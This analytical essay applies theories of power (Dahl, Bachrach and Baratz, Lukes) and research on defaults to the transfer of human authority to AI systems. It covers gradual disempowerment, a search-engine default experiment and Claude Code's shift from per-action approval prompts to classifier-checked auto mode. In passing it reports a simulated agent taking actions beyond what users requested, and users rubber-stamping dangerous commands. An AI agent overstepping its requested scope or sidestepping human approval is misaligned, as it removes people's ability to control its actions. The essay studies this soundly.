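# Non-decisions, defaults and agenda control in the transfer of human authority to AI systems

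## Power over decisions, over agendas and over what people want

Delegation here means that an AI system takes over a choice, or the approval of a choice, that a person used to make. A non-choice is any delegation about which the people affected made no decision. Non-choices include vendors' settings that nobody changed, complaints that never reached a meeting and questions that nobody thought to ask. From the 1950s to the 1970s, political scientists argued about a closely related problem, how to find power when there is no visible decision to study, and most of the useful distinctions come from that argument.

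In an invented example, a company's clerk reads every expense claim and approves or refuses it. The company rents its expenses software, and in spring the vendor ships an update in which an AI model approves claims below £200 and passes only the odd-looking ones to the clerk. The feature is on by default. An administrator could switch it off, but she hasn't opened that settings page in a year. By summer the model approves most claims, although the company's rules still say that the clerk approves expenses. Nobody proposed changing those rules, and no minute or email records a decision to hand the work over.

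Real companies get something similar when they take advice from a commercial language model. Taejin Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over such a model. The vendor controls the first through alignment training, the fine-tuning that pushes a base model toward values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. The customer's prompts and workflows make up the second level, and the individual user's questions the third. Customers can't relax what the vendor fixed at the first. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, on 20 scenarios with two options each, and the aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave good reason for a change. In a separate ranking task, alignment altered which stakeholders came out ahead of which. A manager who adopts that ranking has adopted the vendor's priorities,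 perhaps without knowing that there was anything to adopt. (Park used written scenarios, not working firms. For the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic the evidence is indirect, since there was no unaligned version to compare.)

### Counting wins and defeats

One way to work out who had power over expense claims that summer is to find the decision and see who won it. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, took this approach to power in response to two books of the 1950s by sociologists. Floyd Hunter's described a small elite running an American city, and C. Wright Mills's described one running the United States. Steven Lukes (2005), who took part in the dispute himself, recounts it in *Power* and sets out the test that Dahl proposed in 1958. The researcher defines the supposed elite exactly, collects a fair sample of key decisions in which that elite wanted something different from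 any other likely group, and checks whether the elite regularly got its way. Dahl complained that Hunter and Mills had not seriously tried to examine specific cases.

The test assumed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he identified who had initiated the alternative that was finally adopted, who had vetoed someone else's alternative, and who had made a proposal that failed. He tabulated these as successes and defeats, and considered the participants with the largest share of the successes the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, so Dahl concluded that New Haven had no single ruling elite. This is why the school is called pluralism.

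Applying the same count to the expense claims yields no wins or losses, because nobody at the company proposed or opposed the change. The clerk has lost most of her say over expenses without being defeated in any decision. Dahl's method misses this loss because it requires an open disagreement between people who each want something. He wrote that a key issue should involve actual disagreement between two or more groups.

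However, the political scientist David Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl's *Who Governs?* contains six operational measures of influence, and that his best-known critics attacked only the one about initiating and vetoing. Dahl's abstract concept of power was broad enough to cover the cases they accused him of missing. Even under the measure they attacked, Dahl at one point counts it as a sign of influence when a person initiates a policy "where no opposition appears". Lukes treats this passage as an insight at odds with Dahl's own framework. By this criterion, a vendor shows influence when it ships a function already switched on and customers raise no objection.

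### Keeping matters off the agenda

The count leaves out everything that happens before a decision comes up. E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that every political organisation favours airing some conflicts and suppressing others, simply because it is organised in one way and not another. In his phrase, "organization is the mobilization of bias". The bias lies in shared values and habits, and in procedures such as who may put an item on the agenda, what counts as a proper complaint and how many votes a motion needs. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, the political scientists who made the phrase famous, thought that this bias does not always serve a small elite and frequently benefits a clear majority.

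Bachrach and Baratz used the idea to criticize Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that power is exercised not only in decisions but also by upholding the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view, so that B never gets to raise anything that would seriously hurt A. This is usually called agenda control, the power to determine which cases, options or questions reach the person who decides. Their sharpest example came from the city Dahl had studied, where Mayor Lee's redevelopment proposals went before the Citizens Action Commission. The commission neither vetoed any of them nor initiated any of its own, and Dahl took it to be virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee never brought it anything it would have fought. The list of decisions would be the same in either case, so telling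 the two apart requires knowing what Lee considered and dropped.

They added that people who dominate in this way may not realise it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. The theory therefore doesn't require a conspiracy, which is a large part of why it applies so well to offices and software.

A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined "nondecision-making" as a situation in which the prevailing values, the accepted rules, the existing balance of power between groups or the means of force keep a grievance from growing into one of the "full-fledged issues which call for decisions". The definition therefore requires both a grievance and something that blocks it. A grievance blocked in this way is a latent issue, meaning one that exists but that nobody has put up for decision.

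They distinguished this from deciding not to act and from deciding not to decide, which are both still decisions. A committee that hears a complaint and votes to shelve it has acted on a particular day, and the minutes will show who was present. In nondecision-making, nobody has to take such a step, because the mobilization of bias alone is enough to stop the latent issue from becoming a question for anyone.

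Bachrach and Baratz's example is a small town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz grant that the administrators decided to keep quiet. But no one else's decision about the schools' complaints had caused their silence, because the complaints never came up for a decision.

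In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Lukes presents this as a reply to critics who doubted that anyone could observe a non-event. The new definition gives investigators something to look for, but it fits Springdale less well, unless everyday support for the town's way of doing things also counts as a decision (Bachrach and Baratz were apparently willing to say so). For delegation to AI, the 1963 definition seems better because it separates out the cases where a complaint exists but nobody ever has to rule on it, a distinction the 1970 wording blurs.

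### Shaping what people want

Both accounts apply only where somebody is unhappy. Bachrach and Baratz said that an observer who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree. Lukes questioned this presumption in the first edition of his book in 1974. He argued that A can exercise power over B by getting B to act against B's wishes, but also by shaping those wishes, in which case no conflict arises. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, because it seems natural, or because they have learned to value it. They then have no grievance, so a researcher looking for suppressed complaints would find no more evidence of power than one counting votes.

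Lukes calls power over what people want the third dimension of power, after power over decisions, which Dahl studied, and power over agendas. It leaves what he calls a latent conflict between the interests of those who exercise power and the "real interests" of those they exclude, who may be unaware of those interests. Critics have objected to the phrase "real interests" ever since, because it implies that an observer knows other people's interests better than they do. Dahl had already allowed in 1958 that an elite might influence ideas and opinions enough to produce a false consensus, but he insisted that confirming this would still require something equivalent to his test of concrete decisions.

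Lukes made another criticism of Bachrach and Baratz, arguably more useful here, which was that they focused on decisions, meaning choices that individuals consciously make between alternatives. A system's bias can persist without any such choice, through the habitual behavior of groups and the routine actions and inaction of institutions. Looking for the individual who excluded an issue may therefore be a mistake even when the exclusion is real.

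In the second edition (2005), Lukes conceded that domination is only one species of power. According to Baldwin, he also dropped the claim that A's power over B always works against B's interests (teaching and seat belts were among the counterexamples) and accepted that a person has several interests, which can conflict. The clerk, for example, may well be glad to be rid of four hundred taxi receipts a month, but she has also lost her say over how the company spends money. A third edition (2021) has two new chapters, which, according to the literary agency Georgina Capel's page *Power* (2021), develop the theory and add empirical cases.

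### The right to decide and control over what happens

The theories so far concern people who get their way over others. Organisations also hand out rights to decide, and economists have a distinction for that. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Real authority, in Park's summary of them, flows to whoever controls information and initiative. A manager may have every right to overrule a recommendation, but if she has read only the summary that came with it, she has little to overrule it with. (Bachrach and Baratz use "authority" quite differently. For them B defers to A's authority when B finds the command reasonable by B's own values.)

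Authority can therefore pass to an AI system without anyone amending the rules. At the expenses company, the clerk keeps formal authority over every claim. She has lost real authority over the small ones, because the model's output decides them. She keeps much of it over the odd-looking ones, but the model determines which claims those are, which is agenda control on a small scale. A rough test is whether the outcomes would have been different had she been on holiday. Saying that the model has real authority means only that its output settles the matter, not that the software wants anything or holds an office.

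It may also be the wrong shorthand, since a good deal of the control can belong to the vendor. Park calls the arrangement stacked delegation: the organisation delegates judgement to a system, and an outside company sets the limits of that system's behaviour. He offers a way to express how much room the customer has left. Suppose that under neutral wording a model recommends option B with probability p₀. Better prompts and more context can move that probability, but only within a budget κ, which depends mainly on the vendor's training and policy choices. The unit of the budget is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To tip the recommendation over to option A, the customer has to push the probability of B below one half, and that requires at least

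κ ≥ ½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

The threshold is about 0.51 at p₀ = 0.90, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999. A customer whose model starts at 99.9 per cent needs more than five times the leeway of one whose model starts at 90 per cent, and better prompting cannot raise κ. Park means these bounds as diagnostics and does not claim that vendors build their models this way. Still, the bounds make fairly precise the idea that a manager can hold the right to decide while someone upstream has settled which recommendations she will ever see.

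### Many small steps

One company's expense claims hardly matter to anyone outside it, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such transfers together could gradually end humanity's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, these institutions serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people fed and more or less content. Both influences weaken as AI replaces that labour and thought. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses in one domain spread to the others, since economic power brings political and cultural influence, and the eventual loss of human influence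 could be permanent.

That argument is based on incentives, not measurement. It also assumes that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, identifies as their common assumption.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy, most of the steps by which people lose influence are decisions. A firm hands a task to AI because its competitors have, and a firm that refuses loses ground. Someone chooses each step under pressure, but nobody chooses the combined result. Non-choices would add steps that nobody inside the organisation chose. If those are common, people could gradually lose influence even where competitive pressure is weak, with fewer moments at which anyone might notice and object.

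### Four ways of not choosing

"Nobody decided" can describe four different situations, and the theory above was built for only two of them. The comparison below uses examples from the expenses company.

| What happened | Did anyone decide? | Does anyone object? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else decided and the user did nothing | Yes, but not the user | Not necessarily | The vendor ships the function switched on and the administrator never looks |
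| An issue was suppressed | Not on the issue itself | Yes | Clerks grumble that the model passes duplicate receipts, but only directors may request a change, and directors don't discuss software |
| People's wants were shaped so that no issue arose | Not necessarily | No, though their interests suffer | The vendor's training course treats checking by hand as backward, and new clerks come to think so too |
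| Nobody thought of it | No | No | Clerks lean a little more on the model's suggested verdict each month, and it occurs to nobody that this amounts to handing over the approval |

Suppressed issues are non-decisions in Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 sense, and Lukes's account of power covers shaped wants. Mere thoughtlessness has no corresponding face of power, since it can arise without anyone doing anything to cause it. From outside, it can be very hard to distinguish from shaped wants, because in both cases the observer sees an office where nobody objects. Bachrach and Baratz met the same problem in 1970. They wrote that where everyone appears to acquiesce, there is no way to determine empirically whether the consensus is genuine, and they suggested that the problem might need a philosopher.

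An unchanged software setting usually belongs in the top row of the table. A default is the setting or outcome that applies when the person entitled to choose does nothing. Someone at the vendor chose it, so there was a decision, but in a different organisation from the one that lives with the result. When the vendor replaces one default with another, that is also a decision, and it has a date. The case does not fit the 1963 definition of a non-decision, which requires a grievance and values, rules or power relations that keep it from becoming an issue. The clerk has no grievance, or none yet, so nothing has had to keep one from becoming an issue. The administrator would have met no resistance had she opened the settings page. If her inattention counted as a non-decision, so would every case of someone leaving a setting unchanged.

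The same setting can move to another row, however. If the administrator opens the page, reads it and leaves the function on, she has decided not to act, so the case is no longer a non-choice on her part. If clerks complain and the rules on change requests keep the complaint from reaching anyone who could act on it, the setting becomes the subject of a non-decision, perhaps years after the vendor chose it. Occasionally the vendor made no choice either, because an engineer copied the value from an older product without considering it.

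A default also does not automatically count as an exercise of power by the vendor. On Lukes's original definition, A exercises power over B only when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, and many defaults suit the customer. A vendor that hides the new function from its customers comes closer to what Bachrach and Baratz call manipulation, where people comply without recognising either the source or the exact nature of the demand on them. Announcing the change in release notes that nobody reads is not manipulation on their definition, because the vendor has disguised nothing.

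## Why people stay with a default setting

The administrator at the expenses company hasn't opened the settings page in a year. She may be glad that a model approves the small claims, or she may not know that it does. The vendor's records look the same either way, because they show only that the customer kept the function.

It helps to take the steps in order. The vendor chooses a setting, and the administrator notices it or doesn't. If she notices, she compares it with the alternative, as far as she knows what the alternative is like, and then weighs any improvement against the trouble of switching. She switches only if she gets through all of these steps, so

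share staying = (1 − a) + a × F

where a is the share of users who pay attention, and F is the share of those attentive users for whom switching is not worth its cost. The first term covers people who never compared anything, and the second covers people who compared and stayed.

Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers, and 700 of them still have automatic approval switched on after a year. Very different situations can produce that number, even if inattentive customers have the same tastes as attentive ones.

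| a | F | Looked and stayed | Never looked, would have stayed | Never looked, would rather switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Nobody can tell from the 700 which row is true. If R is the share of people who stay with the default, then F = 1 − (1 − R)/a, and a can be anywhere from 1 − R to 1.

The unchosen delegation in the middle row can also be counted in two ways. Four hundred customers made no decision about it, whatever they would have decided, but only 200 of them would reject their setting if they looked.

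F is itself a mixture. One administrator likes the automatic approvals. Another would slightly prefer the clerk to read every claim, but not enough to file a change request. A third doesn't know how many bad claims the model lets through, and would strongly prefer the clerk's review if she did.

### Paying people to change search engine

Separating inattention from preference takes an experiment, and the most informative one so far is about web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Google has about 90 per cent of the world market. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that logged their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who consistently used one search engine at the start and kept the extension for two months. About 96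 per cent of them began on Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

The control group (52 people) got instructions for changing their bookmarks as a placebo. Bing's share of their searches stayed at about 1 per cent.

In the Active Choice group (149 people), everyone had to name the search engine they wanted as their default, and the survey then walked them through the settings page. This removed inattention and most of the effort of switching as reasons to stay with a default. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users chose to move to Bing. Of those who started on Bing, 14 per cent moved to Google, but that group had only 32 people.

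The Default Change group (136 people) most closely resembles what happens when a vendor ships an update. The researchers offered participants $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave them no further instructions. Eighty-one per cent accepted. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was 66 per cent after one week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. Across the whole group, including those who refused the money, it settled at about 40 per cent after four weeks. The participants came from the same pool in which almost nobody picked Bing when asked, and the payment required them to keep it for only two days.

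The researchers later asked some of those who had stayed on Bing why they had. Thirty-eight per cent said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or that changing back was too much effort. (People could tick more than one answer, and an answer given two months later is weak evidence about what someone was thinking at the time.)

The Switch Bonus group were offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to actively choose a search engine. During the paid period Bing's share was 31 per cent at $1, 64 per cent at $10 and 74 per cent at $25, so many people hardly cared which engine they used and a sizeable minority cared a lot. At the end of the experiment 22 per cent of the group's searches still went to Bing, against 2.5 per cent in the Active Choice group, which differed mainly in not having spent two weeks with Bing.

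The best direct evidence of inattention comes from comparing the Switch Bonus group's 22 per cent with the Default Change group's 40 per cent. Both groups had tried Bing, but only the Switch Bonus group had to choose again afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because one group was paid for two days on Bing and the other for fourteen, and more people took the shorter offer. Still, it is hard to see why so many more of the Default Change group would have stayed if they had all been paying attention.

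The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the people they paid $10, by having the extension reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page without telling them. These users rated Bing lower than others who had switched, but their later use of it fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9). That is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, though a drop of up to 9 points is also consistent with the data.

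### What the estimates mean

Allcott and colleagues fit a model to all of this that contains the formula above in a different notation. They estimate that 34 per cent of users are permanently inattentive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 41. Everyone else has an 82 per cent chance of thinking about the choice in any given fortnight, so a grows with time. On these estimates, it is about 0.54 two weeks after a change and 0.64 after four weeks, and it levels off at 0.66. A vendor that measures retention a fortnight after an update will therefore count as retained some people who will later switch.

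The estimated switching cost is only $0.004 per fortnight, even though 42 per cent of the stayers partly blamed forgetfulness or effort. The figure is so small because it spreads a one-off nuisance over every later fortnight. For someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, it is equivalent to a single cost of about $2, or about $17 at the upper end of the confidence interval. That is negligible compared with years of using a search engine one dislikes, but it could still be enough to put someone off switching on a particular afternoon.

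Allcott and colleagues argue that their results for Google users contradict the theory that inattention is sensible, meaning that people ignore a setting when they correctly guess that checking it wouldn't be worthwhile. Few Google users strongly dislike Google, so on this theory they would have had little reason to think about the setting, and making them choose should have changed many of their choices, but it changed few. People whom the researchers had moved to Bing often strongly preferred Google, so they had good reason to check the setting and should have switched back quickly, but they were slow to do so.

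The effect of inattention depends on what people would have chosen. In the researchers' simulation of the American desktop market, 2.7 per cent of people using Google's browser, Chrome, would pick Bing if they had to choose. With 34 per cent of users inattentive, roughly 1 per cent of Chrome users are left with a search engine they don't want. On Microsoft's browser, Edge, where Bing is the default, 33.8 per cent would pick Google, so the same rate of inattention leaves about 11 per cent with an engine they don't want. Making everyone choose would be worth 8 cents a year to the average Chrome user and nearly $42 to the average Edge user, though the Edge figures are based on few people. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers say the effect on Google's share is small because inattentive users often have the default they would have picked anyway.

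In the simulation, if Bing became the default on Chrome, about 46 per cent of Chrome users would use Bing in the long run. Permanently inattentive people account for 34 of those 46 percentage points. Since about 82 per cent of Chrome users would choose Google even after trying both, about 28 of the 46 points would be people who would prefer Google. A company that looked only at its usage figures could easily mistake the 46 per cent share for evidence that people liked its product.

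### Asking before and asking after

People's preferences can change once they have used something, so even an active choice leaves open which preference should count. When asked to choose without a trial, about 1 per cent of Google users chose Bing. After being paid to use Bing for two weeks, many more chose it, and Google users' ratings of it had risen by more than half a standard deviation. Similarly, a vendor that switches on automatic approval for all its customers might later ask them and find that many really do want to keep it. That would be a real choice, but it would not show that they would have agreed to the function in the first place.

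Whether the later choice vindicates the default depends on why people changed their minds. Of those who stayed on Bing after being paid to use it for two weeks, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it (people could give both answers). The first reason looks like learning, but the second could mean either that they had learned to use Bing well or only that going back had become a bother. Allcott and colleagues tried several versions of their model, including one in which people lose the habit of using Google while they are on Bing, and the predicted market shares hardly changed, so the number of people who stay doesn't show which of these happened. Lukes worried about power that works by shaping what people want. A default can do some of that without anyone intending it, because it affects what people get experience of.

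### Averages across many defaults

Psychologists and economists have tested defaults in dozens of cases besides search engines. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out version of a choice, where the option applies unless people decline it, with an opt-in version. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In choices with two options, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

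It would be tempting to read those 27 points as the share of people who don't pay attention. Under an opt-out rule, the users of an option are the inattentive people, the attentive people who want it, and the attentive people who don't care enough to decline it. Under an opt-in rule they are only the attentive people who want it enough to ask. The difference between the two is

default effect = (1 − a) + a × q

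where q is the share of attentive people whose preference, in either direction, is too weak to justify the cost of switching. So 27 points could mean that 27 per cent of people are inattentive and switching is free. It could also mean that everyone pays attention and 27 per cent don't think the difference worth the bother. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with a forced choice, which are the ones that would help to separate the two.

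The formula also leaves out the effect that a default often has on people's preferences. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. An administrator might reasonably think that the vendor switched automatic approval on because most companies wanted it. If she left it on for that reason, she would be deferring to the vendor rather than overlooking the setting.

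Results varied widely around the average. Forty-six of the 58 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. Differences in how long people had to decide may be one reason. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments that varied this time. The advantage of a default was larger when time was short, and trivial or absent when people had longer. Someone clearing a queue of dialog boxes before a meeting is presumably closer to the hurried condition.

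The average may also be skewed because journals favor successful studies and researchers leave other results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found instead that studies with larger effects seemed to be missing. Adjusting for the missing studies raised the average to 0.80, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. A larger dispute followed in 2022 over "nudges", or changes in how choices are presented, including defaults. A meta-analysis of 447 effects had put the average at 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) lowered that estimate to 0.04 in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*.

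The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates their result for defaults. Defaults are among the nudges that change the structure of a choice. For this category, the correction reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure was 0.23, and the odds were about three to one in favour of some effect.

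Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further and disputes the correction itself. The statistical models behind the correction assume that true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, so the models imply that many failures went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny effects and a few big ones, would fit the same data without those failures. This is a blog post, and its argument doesn't prove that the failures don't exist, but it seems right that an average near zero is compatible with large effects in particular cases. Neither 0.68 nor 0.12 is therefore a good forecast for a new AI function. The dispute doesn't affect the search experiment, which randomised people and measured one default directly.

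### Defaults in AI products

An equivalent experiment on AI would switch a function on for some users and off for others, make a third group choose, and then follow all three groups for months. Nobody seems to have published one yet, but it would be feasible, since companies already randomise AI features. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that before launching its AI search tool, The Washington Post showed 10,922 readers an AI answer above the usual results and 26,639 others ordinary results. That study examines how the feature affected people's news reading, not whether they would have kept it.

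Changes to ChatGPT allow a rough before-and-after comparison. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it added a router, software that sends each question to either a fast, cheap model or a slower "reasoning" model. Users had previously picked the model from a menu, so the router was itself a small delegation. According to dev.ua, a site relaying a report in WIRED, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December OpenAI removed the automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its Go plan, and made its GPT-5.2 Instant model their default. They could still choose a reasoning model by hand.

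The change in usage is large, but it shows very little about what people wanted. There was no control group, and the original 1 per cent may have included nearly everyone who cared, or only the few who understood the menu.

Inattention is probably at least as common when people delegate decisions to AI as when they search the web. The people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment made about 11 searches a day and saw the results of each one, so they were constantly reminded which engine they were using. The clerk at the expenses company never sees the claims that the model approves. She would notice the change mainly by having less work, and a mistake might not be found until an audit.

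Switching costs are likely to be higher as well. Allcott and colleagues note that their participants did not sign up on devices managed by an employer, so they may have underestimated the cost of leaving a default set by an institution. Often one administrator chooses for a whole organisation, and the clerk can't switch at all. Some products also make refusal temporary. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of interface design, found that the workspace app Notion adds an AI summary field to new databases by default, and that turning off an AI feature on Google Play was not permanent. The cost of leaving Google looked small because it was a single $2 nuisance spread over years, but a user who has to refuse again every fortnight incurs that cost each time.

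Preferences about delegating to AI are harder to guess than preferences about search engines. Most Google users had a settled view of Google, but many people haven't decided whether they want software to act for them, and they may come to like it. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students a website to manage, and 50 of them could either hand tasks to an AI assistant or do them by hand. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. The type of task made no significant difference, even though some tasks involved deleting things. If that holds outside a student sample, a single default for delegation will suit some people and annoy others almost regardless of the task, and the average F will describe neither group well.

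A person facing a default may also let software decide whether to keep it. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested language models in a game originally designed for people, in which players could accept a preselected basket of prizes or pay to look inside the alternatives. The models responded more strongly to nudges like this than people do. If an administrator asks an AI agent to review her software settings, the agent may therefore endorse the vendor's choices.

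*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) includes the nearest thing to an active-choice group for AI delegation. In one arm of the experiment, people without a software background had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action by a simulated agent: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. So if most users kept a vendor's "allow" default, that would be poor evidence that they would have chosen it themselves. The same applies to settings users keep after a vendor moves them toward fewer approvals, as Anthropic did with its coding agent Claude Code.

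But choosing "ask" didn't mean that participants refused much. The agent in Yan's experiment sometimes went beyond what the user had requested. Under the rules participants had written, 148 of these actions went through, and in 133 of them the participant had seen the agent's request and approved it.

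## How approval of an AI agent's actions moved from users to software

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads and edits a user's files. It also runs shell commands, the typed instructions that install software, delete folders or send data to other machines. Anthropic, which makes it, originally had it stop before each edit or command and show an approval prompt, which asked the user to allow or refuse that action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". By the end of September 2026, in most new sessions where nobody had changed any settings, a second model judged the riskier actions and the agent carried out most of the others without asking anyone.

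The clerk at the expenses company lost her say over claims she never saw. Users of Claude Code had almost the opposite problem, because they were asked to approve or refuse actions dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### Users who turned the prompts off

Even under the old default, a user could let a whole session run without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so no second model was checking the automatically approved actions.

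The product asked for approval by default, so somebody must have chosen the setting in each of these sessions. The reason for the rise from 20 to 40 per cent is less clear. Anthropic suggests that users steadily came to trust the product more, but adds that some may just have been changing a default that didn't suit them. The sample also covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

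Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops), and more experienced people interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. A newcomer who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

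That seems right, but interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for refusing an action beforehand. Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) and because the agent seemed slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Relatively few of these interruptions may have been meant to stop an action the user objected to. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And a user can't interrupt a deletion that takes half a second, whereas an approval prompt would hold it until she answered.

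### Users who kept the prompts and said yes

Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company infers that many users click through without reading. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent can propose before starting a larger piece of work.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show on its own whether users agreed or weren't paying attention, and the same is true of customers who keep a default. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too. The comparison with plans helps only a little, because a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command that lists a folder's contents, and users who reject a plan are often just asking for a better one.

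Users' own settings are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them practically equivalent to allowing every command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts almost entirely.

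The user chooses a rule of this kind, but perhaps after dozens of prompts in one afternoon and just to avoid more of them. The rule then applies for months, to commands she hadn't thought of when she wrote it.

The best evidence that people stop reading permission prompts comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage. In total, 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

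Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so combining both sets of refusals would have raised the total to 943. That leaves 110 commands that neither stopped.

The testers had no production database to lose, and someone paid by a research vendor may well click faster than an engineer working on her own code, so 13.6 per cent could easily be too low for real work. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as low at the start. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may already have been the fast clickers. Yan's experiment, which Anthropic didn't run, points the same way as the decline.

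The 89 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, because a checker that refused everything would score 100 per cent on this test.

### What auto mode does with an action

The classifier that approves actions in place of the user is only part of auto mode. Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*, gives a fixed order in which the software handles each action.

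1. It applies the user's own rules. A rule that forbids an action or demands a prompt still works. Auto mode sets aside rules that allow almost anything, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder mostly go ahead with no review. Some protected files are exceptions, and the first read outside the folder brings up a prompt.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that sees the user's messages and the proposed action. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment.
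4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries another way or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the prompts back.

The second step removes the requirement that users approve each file edit, without replacing it with approval by a classifier. For the many users with very broad rules, the third step instead adds a check where there had been none.

Users keep some influence over the classifier through what they write. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, the classifier treats that as a reason to block publishing until the user lifts the ban. Anthropic warns that the ban can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

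According to the documentation, auto mode affects more than permissions: it also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The agent therefore decides some questions about what the user meant that it might otherwise have asked her.

### From opting in to opting out

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Developers had to enable it when starting the program, and it was off by default in the desktop app. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a user's guide written before the default changed, tells administrators to enable it in their organisation's settings. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced the mode for customers who rent Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By July, those customers no longer had to opt in to make it available, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*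 (2026). Until August, however, a session still started with approval prompts on unless someone had changed the setting.

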